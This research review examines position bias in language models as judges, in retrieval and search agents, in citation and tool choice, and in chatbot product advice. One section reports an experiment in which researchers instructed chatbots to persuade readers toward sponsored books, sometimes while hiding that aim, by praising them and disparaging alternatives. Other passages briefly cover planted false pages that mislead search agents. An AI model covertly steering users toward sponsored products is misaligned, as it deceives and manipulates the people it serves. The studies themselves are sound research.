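Human votes are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a large language model to pick the better answer instead. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 of these *LLM judges* with more than 150,000 judgements on 22 tasks. They used three measures:

- *Repetition stability* is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt several times.
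- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* shows which place benefits when the winner changes. For a choice between two answers, the formula reduces to the share of pairs in which the judge picked the second place both times, minus the share in which it picked the first place both times. It runs from −1 (always first) to +1 (always second).

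The table shows six of the judges on two sets of tasks, one of general questions and one about software development.

| Judge | Stability, general | Consistency, general | Fairness, general | Consistency, software | Fairness, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
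| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

A judge choosing at random would be consistent on half of the pairs, so 0.57 is a poor score. Claude 3 Haiku scored below 0.5 on the software tasks because it nearly always picked whichever answer came second.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the high stability that these changes of winner are not random. That is convincing for GPT-4o, which almost never changed its verdict on an identical prompt but changed the winner in 24 per cent of pairs when the answers swapped places. It is less convincing for the weaker judges. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times, and random verdicts would give an average stability of 0.75. Claude 3 Haiku's stability of 0.89 means that two identical prompts produce different verdicts about 22 per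 cent of the time, so chance could account for about half of the 43 per cent of general pairs in which it changed the winner.

Adding a third answer lowered consistency on the general questions from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Judges favour different positions, so no single correction works for all of them. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, three judges leaned towards the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 per cent of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Other judges showed little preference. When those in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked five answers, the answer in each position came top between 17.9 and 22.4 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected if position had no effect. But a judge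 can often change its verdict when the answers are reordered and still look balanced overall, if the changes favour different positions on different questions.

GPT-4o was also a poor stand-in for the people in *PRISM-X*. The researchers gave it each participant's profile and had it talk to the four chatbots and rank them. It ranked the first chatbot top 44.9 per cent of the time and the last 7.2 per cent, whereas people slightly favoured the last.

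### Close calls, good options and poor ones

Shi and colleagues found that when the order of two answers was swapped, judges were more consistent if one answer was clearly better. Their measure of the difference in quality exaggerates this link, because it comes from the judges' own verdicts and counts a change of winner as a tie. Frequent changes therefore make the answers look closer in quality. For example, if a judge changes its verdict on half of the pairs, an answer's win rate must be between 25 and 75 per cent, however much better or worse the answer is.

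Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), avoided this problem by controlling the difficulty. Five models chose between a right and a wrong answer to factual questions in Italian, first with a passage that contained the answer and then without it. The models also chose between pairs of longer answers that people had rated, and between pairs of arguments from an online debating forum, where only one argument in each pair had changed the mind of the person it addressed. The table shows how often two of the models chose the better option.

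| Task | Gemma 3 12B: better option first | Gemma 3 12B: better option second | Gemini 1.5: better option first | Gemini 1.5: better option second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, with the passage | 92% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| Facts, without the passage | 70% | 66% | 77% | 61% |
| Longer answers | 74% | 56% | 79% | 49% |
| Arguments | 30% | 82% | 32% | 81% |

Order hardly mattered when the passage settled the question, but it mattered a great deal when the models compared arguments. All five favoured the second argument, and Gemma picked it about three quarters of the time. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this preference from online discussions, in which a strong argument often follows and rebuts a weaker one. The models also saw the two arguments without the post to which they replied, which made the choice harder than it was for the people in the debate.

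Whether a model favours the first or second option can depend on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three small models choose between similar CVs and between paint colours for a child's room, both sorted into four levels of quality. The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but they switched at different levels. With CVs, Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate in the top two levels, while GPT-4o-mini did so only in the top level.

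With three poor options, the models tended to choose one in a later position, sometimes the middle. GPT-4o-mini, set to answer with almost no randomness, always chose the middle one of three plain colours. These models are small and now old, but the results suggest that a correction for a judge's position bias may not work on bad answers if it was measured on good ones.

### Newer judges still differ widely

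In *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues tested newer models on 1,858 pairs of research plans. One plan in each pair came from a published machine learning paper, and the other was the same plan with a serious flaw added. They showed each model the pairs in both orders and asked it to pick the sounder plan each time. A model that was right in only one order must have chosen the same position both times.

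| Judge | Pairs in which it chose the same place both times | Share of those in which it had correctly explained the flaw in one order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92% |

Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9 per cent of pairs. Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on 43 per cent of pairs, although counting each order separately, it was right about 66 per cent of the time. When a model was right in just one order, it was usually the order with the sound plan first.

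Judges usually saw the flaw even when they made these mistakes. A second model read the reasoning behind the correct verdicts and found that it usually identified the planted flaw and explained why it mattered. When the answers were swapped, the same judge might treat that flaw as normal practice or even as a strength. Order therefore seems to affect how a judge weighs a flaw as well as whether it finds one.

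The percentages are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for a group of models. They also ran most tests only once in each order, so some changes of verdict could be due to chance.

Swapping the order can change even more choices on questions of taste. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice in nearly half of the pairs when the qualities swapped places. These questions had no right answer, and Yazan had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the result may not apply to a judge that has time to compare two real answers.

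How much order sways the same judge can also vary from task to task. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 27 tests in which older models chose between descriptions written by people and by AI. Depending on the test, order alone decided between 8 and 84 per cent of the choices, with a median of 40 per cent.

### A swap test, worked through

Suppose a judge compares answers from two AI systems, Alder and Birch, on 100 questions, once in each order. In this invented example, Alder wins 70 comparisons when its answer comes first and 40 when it comes second. The two verdicts on each question explain the difference.

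| Winner with Alder first | Winner with Birch first | What the judge followed | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Alder | Alder's answer | 35 |
| Birch | Birch | Birch's answer | 25 |
| Alder | Birch | The first place | 35 |
| Birch | Alder | The second place | 5 |

The judge's consistency is 60 per cent, and its fairness score is 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.30. The researcher has to decide what to do with the 40 questions where the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

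A common solution is to count a verdict as a tie if it changes when the answers are swapped. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) used this rule to compare two chatbots on 500 conversations, giving a win only when the verdict was the same in both orders. If each side gets half a point for a tie, Alder scores 35 points from wins and 20 from ties, or 55 per cent. Averaging its win rates in the two orders, 70 and 40 per cent, gives the same result.

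The researcher could instead drop the 40 questions, which gives Alder 35 wins out of 60, or 58 per cent. But the remaining questions are probably the easy ones, and each judge would keep a different set. Mittal and colleagues scored 13 judges on how well they predicted developers' choices, with and without the inconsistent verdicts. On chat replies about code, the small judge Atla Selene 1 Mini agreed with developers on 63.8 per cent of the pairs it judged consistently, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4 with 64.5 per cent. Over all pairs, Selene scored 19.0 per cent and Claude 52.4 per cent. Selene had apparently given a valid and consistent verdict on only about 30 per cent of them.

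Across the three kinds of coding task, leaving out inconsistent verdicts raised the scores of general-purpose models by 8 to 24 points and those of models trained as judges by 10 to 45. Even then, the best judges' rate of agreement with developers was only 6 to 18 points above chance.

### Why averaging pulls results towards a tie

If order settles a share *p* of the questions, and Alder wins a share *q* of the rest, its average score over both orders is

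score = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × *q*

When order alone decides the judge's choice, showing the two answers in both orders gives Alder one win and one loss, whatever the answers are like. If this happens on a share *p* of the questions, the averaged preference's distance from 50 per cent is multiplied by 1 − *p*. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), whose data Żatuchin reanalysed, gives an extreme example. If a model takes the first item regardless of content in 80 per cent of cases, and prefers AI-written text in 90 per cent of the others, the averaged preference is only 58 per cent. At Żatuchin's median of 40 per cent for *p*, a preference of 70 per cent would appear as 62 per cent.

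A leaderboard whose judge sometimes chooses by position will make its models look more alike than they are. Two leaderboards with different judges can also show different gaps between the same models, even if the judges agree whenever they judge by content.

Yazan argues that ties only move scores towards 50 per cent and don't create a false winner. That holds if the questions settled by order would otherwise split evenly, or in the same direction as the rest. But suppose that, without the influence of order, the judge would prefer Birch on 30 of the 40 such questions in the worked example. Birch would then win 55 to 45, although Alder leads 55 to 45 in the averaged result.

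Asking again can sometimes recover these hidden preferences. Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which one option is worth 5, the other is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so a swap test gives a tie. If the first option's value also varies at random by up to 0.4 in either direction, the better option wins 87.5 per cent of the time when it comes first and 37.5 per cent when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins 62.5 per cent of the time, which reveals the preference.

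In the paint experiment, the models set to minimal randomness chose the option in the same position at least 98 per cent of the time. When Yin and colleagues increased the randomness and repeated the test many times, they found a significant preference in eight of 12 combinations of model and quality level. In those eight, order had overridden a real preference rather than just breaking ties. The method needs many more judgements than a simple swap test, and it recovers the model's preference, which may differ from people's.

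Scoring each answer on its own removes order effects, but the judge can no longer compare the answers. In the test by Ebadian and colleagues, every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate when it scored the research plans separately. Opus 4.6, which had the worst position bias, lost the least accuracy.

When AI verdicts become training data, how developers handle verdicts that depend on the order of the answers affects what a chatbot learns. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training on AI preferences, found that when the order of two summaries was swapped, Google's largest PaLM 2 model still chose the same position for 18 per cent of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56 per cent. If developers label each of these pairs as half a win for each summary, training pushes the reward model to give both the same score. That is correct if the summaries are equally good, but if the order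 effect hid a real difference in quality, the reward model learns to ignore that difference.

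## When a model reads the ranking first

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. A search step ranks documents, and a language model reads them in that order and writes the answer. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. The order of the documents can change the answer even though the user never sees the ranking.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for a quiet hotel, and the search step finds five reviews. The first praises the Mill and the fifth the Garden. A model that gives more weight to what it reads first will recommend the Mill, and the traveller can't tell that the order of the reviews affected the recommendation. The traveller also has fewer sources to check than on a search page. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports an average of 4.3 links per reply from AI search engines, compared with 10 from traditional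 ones.

### Documents in the middle of a long input

In the best-known study, from 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models made good use of material at the beginning and end of a long input but often missed material in the middle. They called this "lost in the middle". The pattern looks like the serial-position curve for people recalling a list of words, although a model still has the whole text available when it answers.

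Those models are now obsolete, and later results depend on the task. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested Claude on looking up facts identified by an exact drug, target and type of laboratory test. Performance didn't dip for facts in the middle, even when the facts filled 97.5 per cent of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested models on long records of a person's activities, where the relevant evidence is less clear-cut, and performance often dropped when that evidence was in the middle. That test didn't fully control position, because facts that appeared early had more chances to come up again later.

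A model's training also affects how much position matters. *LongCrafter* (2026) reports tests in which researchers put the document with the answer at different places in a list of 20. One small model's accuracy fell to about 40 per cent as the document moved down the list, but the same model trained on different data found it almost every time, wherever it was.

These tests usually surround one useful document with irrelevant ones, while a real search returns a messier mixture. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* They first gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, one relevant passage and four harmless ones. It answered 80.8 per cent of questions correctly when the relevant passage came first, 79.0 per cent when it came second and 82.7 per cent when it came last.

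They then gave four models the top five passages from a real search and tried several orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model used passages best. No order did significantly better than a random shuffle. Qwen scored 71.7 per cent with the tailored order and 71.0 per cent with the shuffle.

Cuconasu and colleagues explain that a good search step also finds passages that look relevant but mislead the model. More than 60 per cent of questions had at least one highly misleading passage in the top ten. These passages also have the most influence at the beginning and end, so moving the top-ranked passages there increases the influence of both the harmful and the useful ones. All four models are now old, and the questions had short factual answers.

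A model's average score can stay the same even when individual answers change. Giving more weight to the top-ranked passage improves the answer when that passage is right and worsens it when the passage is wrong, so the effects can cancel out across questions. Order may also affect the slant of an answer that is neither right nor wrong. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the political bias of answers from Llama and Gemma models depended most on the first documents, while the bias of Qwen's answers depended more evenly on all of them.

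### Agents that choose what to open

A *search agent* is a model that writes its own queries and decides which results to open, so it can overlook a document much as a person can. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results contained one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one irrelevant document. The researchers changed only whether the document with the right name ranked above or below the one with the wrong name. An agent could take up to three actions before answering, with each search or opened document counting as one.

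In a second test, the models couldn't search but received all the relevant documents in full. The table shows how many percentage points more often six of the models gave the wrong answer when a document supporting it came first.

| Model | Effect when searching | Effect with all documents supplied | Searches that ended without a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
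| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The order had a small effect on GLM-5 partly because the model named neither person in 89 per cent of trials, which left few answers that could change.

The two tests also differed in how much the evidence favoured the right answer. In the researchers' worked example, three documents supported the right person and two the wrong one. A model that received all five could count them, but an agent that opened the two relevant documents on the first page had only one supporting each person. Xiao and Yu therefore don't treat the comparison as a measure of the effect of searching alone.

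The order of results affected some agents mainly by changing which documents they opened. When the wrong document was ranked first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the right document and in 43 per cent of the 142 where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer in 66 per cent of those trials, so order must also have affected how it weighed the two documents.

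Agents don't always open the top result. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes an experiment that put a page with the correct answer at the top of the first results. Two agents opened a decisive source in 36 to 46 per cent of episodes. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for one agent and by 10 for the other, though the second gain could be due to chance. Part of any gain came from the page's presence rather than its rank, since the agents' own searches had found it less than half the time.

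According to *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a single plausible false page at the top of the search results badly misled leading models, even when they could easily reach correct sources. The experiment didn't test the same page lower down, so it doesn't show how much the top position contributed.

Two experiments that varied the rank of misleading material found that it made little difference. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), agents that gather many sources for a long report adopted false conclusions 66.2 per cent of the time when misleading results came first and 64.5 per cent when they came last. The amount of research left after an agent encountered the false material mattered far more. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) found that rank did not significantly affect how often Gemini 3 Flash endorsed planted content. An agent that reads everything its search returns is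 less likely to miss the lower results.

### Which sources a reply cites

Order may also affect which sources a model cites. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had an agent running on GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions, with five results per search. It cited 85.1 per cent of the documents it first saw ranked first and 42.8 per cent of those it first saw ranked fifth. As on a booking site, this gap combines any effect of position with differences in quality.

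To separate the two, they chose pairs of documents from the same search that supported the same fact. They swapped the order of each pair, left everything else the agent had read unchanged, and had the model write its answer again. The model cited a document 7.9 percentage points more often when that document was the higher of the two. The gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and in a further 56 pairs it was zero. Citations also depend heavily on chance. When the model rewrote an answer from the same material, 15 per cent of its decisions about whether to cite a document changed.

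Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) found a far stronger effect in *What Gets Cited*. They gave six models two product reviews as their only search results and recorded which review each answer cited first. When the reviews matched in substance, the models' first citation was almost always the review listed first, at estimated odds of more than 1,700 to 1.

In the second experiment, about 86 per cent of answers cited only one page, so the model had to pick one of two nearly equivalent reviews. By contrast, the GPT-5.4 agent typically cited six documents in an answer, which left room for both documents in a pair. Vishwakarma and colleagues also compared reviews that differed in substance, showing each pair in both orders. The models almost always chose a review of the right product over a review of an unrelated one. Some of the models they tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, but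 the set also included GPT-5.2.

### Choosing a tool, a product or an image

An AI agent may choose a weather service or an email program from a directory without showing its user the options. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models a request and two tool listings, and required them to use one of the tools. The table shows how many percentage points more often they picked a tool when it came first than when it came second. The figures in the last two rows are for the tool that could do the job.

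| The two listings | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | +72 | +72 |
| Equivalent, with no praise | +47 | +78 |
| One tool does not cover the region or language | 0 | 0 |
| One tool's numerical limit is too low, but its description includes praise | −71 | −14 |
| The same limits in separate fields, with no praise | −20 | 0 |

The 72-point gap between identical listings means that the models picked the first one 86 per cent of the time. Programmers in Copilot Arena picked the first option equally often, but they had an easier key to press for it. Neither model ever picked a tool that didn't cover the region or language, so order made no difference in those cases.

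Numerical limits were harder for nano. In one request involving a 300 MB file, one tool accepted files of up to 5 MB and the other up to 2 GB. Across such requests, nano picked the capable tool 84 per cent of the time when neither description contained praise. This fell to 49 per cent when the weaker tool's description included praise such as "world-class", even though the text still contained the information needed to choose correctly. With that praise added, nano strongly favoured whichever tool was listed second.

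Larger models also show position bias, but not always towards the first item. In an earlier exploratory test with two neutral listings, Wang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first only 21 per cent of the time.

Position seems to matter less when products differ in price and ratings. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommend skincare products from lists of ten. Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings, position 6.5 per cent and brand 1.2 per cent. These shares depend on the products the researchers created. If all ten had been almost equally good, ratings, prices and reviews would have explained less, and position or brand probably more. When the products had identical details, the models recommended the only real brand in all 670 trials, but a rating advantage of less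 than 0.1 stars gave an invented brand an even chance of being recommended instead.

The image-selection experiment mentioned earlier, from *When the Judge Acts*, shows that position bias can give people a worse result. The model that picked the first image far more often than chance had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Reordering the images changed its choice for 60 per cent of requests. For one request, people had rated the three images 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83 out of 1 for how well they matched it, and the model returned whichever came first.

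A related model with 8 billion parameters showed almost no position bias. Keeping only the choices that stayed the same in every order left the smaller model with much better images, but for the larger model this filter mostly discarded good decisions. A remedy for position bias can therefore do harm when a model has little of it.

### Up to 160 candidates

Longer lists make choosing harder for models as well as for people. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the one correct option among 5 to 160 candidates, in tasks such as picking a diagnosis from medical records. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and the models increasingly picked options near the top. When the researchers moved the correct answer further down, the models found it less often, especially in long lists.

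Adding thousands of words of irrelevant material did much less damage than adding candidates, so the length of the text was not the main cause. The models also didn't simply fail to process the later options. A model's *attention* weights set how much each part of the input influences the next step. They are different from human attention, but they can show whether a model is largely ignoring part of a list. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave the later options more weight and still mostly picked early ones.

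Lin and colleagues then asked a model the same question several times with the candidates in different orders and combined its answers. With 160 candidates, this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners worked about as well. Most of these results, including the tests of both remedies, come from small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger commercial model also became less accurate as lists grew, but this doesn't show that it favoured candidates near the top.

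### Music Lab with AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues' replication of Music Lab seems to contradict these results, because most models had little preference for songs at the top of the list. The researchers created 168,480 agents from 13 models and gave each agent an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each agent read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

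In the independent worlds, which listed the titles in random order without counts, most models picked from all 48 positions about equally often. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, two small models, slightly favoured the early positions. People in the original experiment favoured the top of a shuffled list much more strongly, perhaps because few read all 48 titles.

The models were much more easily swayed by popularity. In eight worlds per model, agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, still in random order. In another eight, the most recommended songs came first, and the instructions said so. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each of these worlds departed from the independent one with the formula

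*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) × log(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*))

where *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of recommendations in the world with counts and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world. *D* is zero if the shares are identical. With counts in random order, the models' average *D* was about nine times the figure for people. With songs sorted by popularity, it was about four times as high.

Position can't explain the first of these results, since a popular song was as likely to be at the bottom of the list as at the top. The agents were following the displayed numbers. Sorting the songs increased *D* further in 12 of the 13 models, either because popular songs were now at the top or because the instructions drew attention to popularity.

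A few early choices could therefore decide the outcome. When Gemma 3 4B saw the sorted list, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of later agents with a correlation of 0.998. The correlation between a song's appeal in the independent world and its success was only 0.12. For GPT-5, a stronger model that reasons before answering, the two correlations were 0.89 and 0.82. Reasoning models generally stayed closer to their independent choices than other models did.

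The comparison with people is only rough because the agents read lyrics instead of listening, had to choose exactly four songs, and saw a list even where people had seen a grid. These differences don't affect the comparison between a model's choices with and without counts.

### When the content settles the choice

A model with a constant preference for the first place can show a large position effect in one test and none in another. The Bradley–Terry formula with an order term, introduced with the code completions, explains how. In this invented example, being first multiplies an option's odds of being chosen by 6.1, roughly enough to produce the 72-point gap between identical tools.

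| Odds in the option's favour from content alone | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 86% | 14% | 72 points |
| 10 to 1 | 98% | 62% | 36 points |
| 1,000 to 1 | more than 99.9% | 99.4% | less than 1 point |

The zero for tools with the wrong coverage therefore doesn't show that the models had lost their preference for the first position. That preference could return as soon as two tools were similar. The formula doesn't fit every case, though, since nano switched to favouring the second tool when praise accompanied a low limit.

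The same reasoning may explain the song results. In the independent worlds, the models' recommendations were more than twice as unequal as people's downloads, which suggests that many agents liked the same songs. If a model clearly preferred a few songs, their positions in the list would have had little effect on its choices. In the lists of up to 160 candidates, by contrast, the models' scores for the correct answer fell towards their scores for the best wrong answer as the list grew, so order had more influence.

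A difference in content can settle a model's choice only if the model notices it. A 5 MB limit rules out a 300 MB file, for example, but the model has to compare the two sizes. Stronger models should miss fewer such differences, but they can't find one between equivalent options. Mini had a larger order gap than the smaller nano when the tools were equivalent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, often followed the order when the documents it had found disagreed.

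## Where the comparison with ranked lists fails for conversational answers

A *conversational answer* is a reply in prose or speech that may name several options without presenting them as a ranked list. If a traveller asks a chatbot for a quiet hotel, the reply may describe one hotel in two paragraphs, mention another in one sentence and end by asking about the traveller's budget.

Research on lists usually assumes that people see several items at once, in a similar format, and can skip any of them. It also assumes that the order expresses a ranking and stays the same from day to day, and that a click reveals a choice. Each of these assumptions can fail in a chat.

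### What product advice looks like

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited product advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI overviews. In September 2026 they submitted 117 short questions that users had typed to chatbots, asking each service every question three times. They collected 836 replies, of which 700 named a product or brand. They checked a language model's labels against their own, then used the model to label the replies.

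| Share of replies naming a product or brand that… | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| state a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| call a product the best, overall or in a category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| group products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |
| ask the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

When a conversational answer groups options by category, their order no longer reflects their rank. The third hotel on a booking site is usually third because the software scored it below two others. In a reply that names the best hotel for families, then for nightlife, then for quiet, the third hotel is the top choice for quiet, and a traveller who wants quiet can go straight to it. Position could still matter to someone who has no particular need and settles for whatever comes first.

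A reply may also name only one hotel. There is then no position effect to measure, because the list has no second position. Readers can't choose the omitted hotels from that reply, just as they can't click on a post that a feed ranks too low for anyone to reach.

When a reply ends with a question, the user's answer can change the options and their order, so they are less fixed than in a ranked list. If a traveller looking for a hotel says their budget is small, the next reply may start with a hotel that came last in the previous one, or with a new one. An analyst who records only the hotels' positions in the first reply would miss this change.

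The audit recorded what the services wrote but did not measure how people reacted. It found a readable overview in only 134 of 351 Google searches. The researchers used ChatGPT and Gemini from the Netherlands without logging in, so people with accounts and long chat histories may get different advice.

### Why "my pick" is content

When a chatbot says "my pick is the Garden," it makes a claim about quality that the order of a list can only hint at. The reader can believe or doubt that claim, and the recommendation stays the same even if the chatbot names the Garden last.

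An experiment could separate the effect of order from the effect of a recommendation by varying them independently. In an invented example, a reply describes two equally good hotels. A hotel's odds of being chosen are multiplied by 1.5 if it is named first and by 6 if it is recommended.

| The reply recommends | Travellers choosing the Mill when it comes first | Travellers choosing the Mill when it comes second |
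|---|---|---|
| The Mill | 90% | 80% |
| Neither hotel | 60% | 40% |
| The Garden | 20% | 10% |

Changing only the order of the two hotels moves the Mill's share by 10 or 20 percentage points, while changing only which one the chatbot recommends moves it by 70. But if the chatbot always names its pick first, its logs contain only the cases where the Mill is both recommended and listed first, with a 90% share, or neither, with a 10% share. An analyst who treated the replies as ranked lists would attribute the whole 80-point difference to position.

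Options in a conversational answer are harder to shuffle than items in a ranked list because their descriptions can depend on what came before. Phrases like "another option is" and "cheaper than the previous one" make sense only after another option has been mentioned. To test the effect of order, researchers would have to write descriptions that make sense in any position, keep them the same length, and test the linking words separately.

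### The closest test with human choices

No published experiment seems to have randomised the order of options within a prose reply and measured what people chose. The closest is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States chose a book to receive after the study. Some used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading chatbots of the time, which showed its suggestions in a carousel, a row of items that people swipe through.

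The software had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better than the others on average. On the search page, sponsored books took the first two of the ten places on each screen. In one chat group, they came first in the carousel, with their ordinary descriptions. In the other three chat groups, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

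| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Top of each search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chat carousel, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

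People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. When sponsored books came first in the carousel, people picked one 26.8 per cent of the time, which was clearly above chance but not significantly above the rate on the search page. If one book in five was sponsored, people chose a sponsored book in first place about one and a half times as often as the average unsponsored book, and about six times as often when the chatbot argued for it.

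The carousel result is good evidence of a modest position effect in a chat window, but a carousel is a small list, and people may have favoured the first book partly to avoid swiping. Salvi and colleagues also compared the first place with chance rather than showing some people the sponsored book in fourth or fifth place.

The 34-point gap between neutral wording and persuasion measures the combined effect of everything the chatbots did to persuade people, and a phrase like "my pick" could be only a small part of that. The chatbots described sponsored books in superlatives and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about other books, which they described flatly or with caveats.

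Criticism of the other books predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored one. This doesn't prove that criticism works better, because the chatbots chose when to use each tactic. But it does suggest another difference from ranked lists. A chatbot can give one option a paragraph and another half a sentence, whatever their order, while a search page gives every link a snippet of similar length.

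Two other experiments recorded people's choices but provide less evidence about position effects in a chat. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had 348 people pick 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts. The catalogues were in random order, an order chosen by ChatGPT, or an order ChatGPT had tailored to the person. The order made no significant difference to how varied people's choices were, and little to how unusual they were. But those measures can miss a position effect, because people who pick from the top of differently ordered catalogues could make equally varied choices.

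In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the order of the products changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, and a lower price changed them by 9.4 points. Neither effect was statistically significant, so the experiment may have been too small to detect ordinary influences.

### A new order each time

A booking site may show the same hotels in nearly the same order for days, but a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question within hours. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how far the products in repeated replies overlapped:

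overlap = products in both replies / products in either reply

Two replies that each name five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product, 0.25 if they share two and 0.43 if they share three. The average overlap was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI overviews. These averages are somewhat too low, because the researchers counted different names for the same product as different products. Even so, two of ChatGPT's replies to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT reply and an AI overview.

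The presentation also changed between replies. For 27 to 40 per cent of questions, depending on the service, only some of the three replies called a product the best.

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) studied the order of items in 60,000 replies. Two answers to the same question named different items first 32 per cent of the time. This happened even when both answers contained the same items. When two items came first about equally often, asking the question 25 times identified the more frequent one only 60 per cent of the time.

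Position effects can do less harm when the order varies between users. If the Mill comes first for a third of travellers and the Garden for the rest, neither hotel always benefits from the top place. The NBER achieved something similar by shuffling its list of papers for each reader. But each traveller still sees only one order, which may influence them as much as a fixed order would.

People might find it harder to learn to trust the order of a chatbot's suggestions when that order keeps changing. Participants in Fong and colleagues' experiment came to favour the top places because those places repeatedly held better products. Someone who asks a chatbot about hotels once a year, and sees a different order each time, gets little evidence about whether the first hotel named is usually the best. They may still expect it to be because of their experience with search engines.

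When a chatbot lists the same items in a different order from one reply to the next, it probably also describes them differently. To test the effect of order alone, researchers would still need to keep each item's description the same.

### One answer with no list

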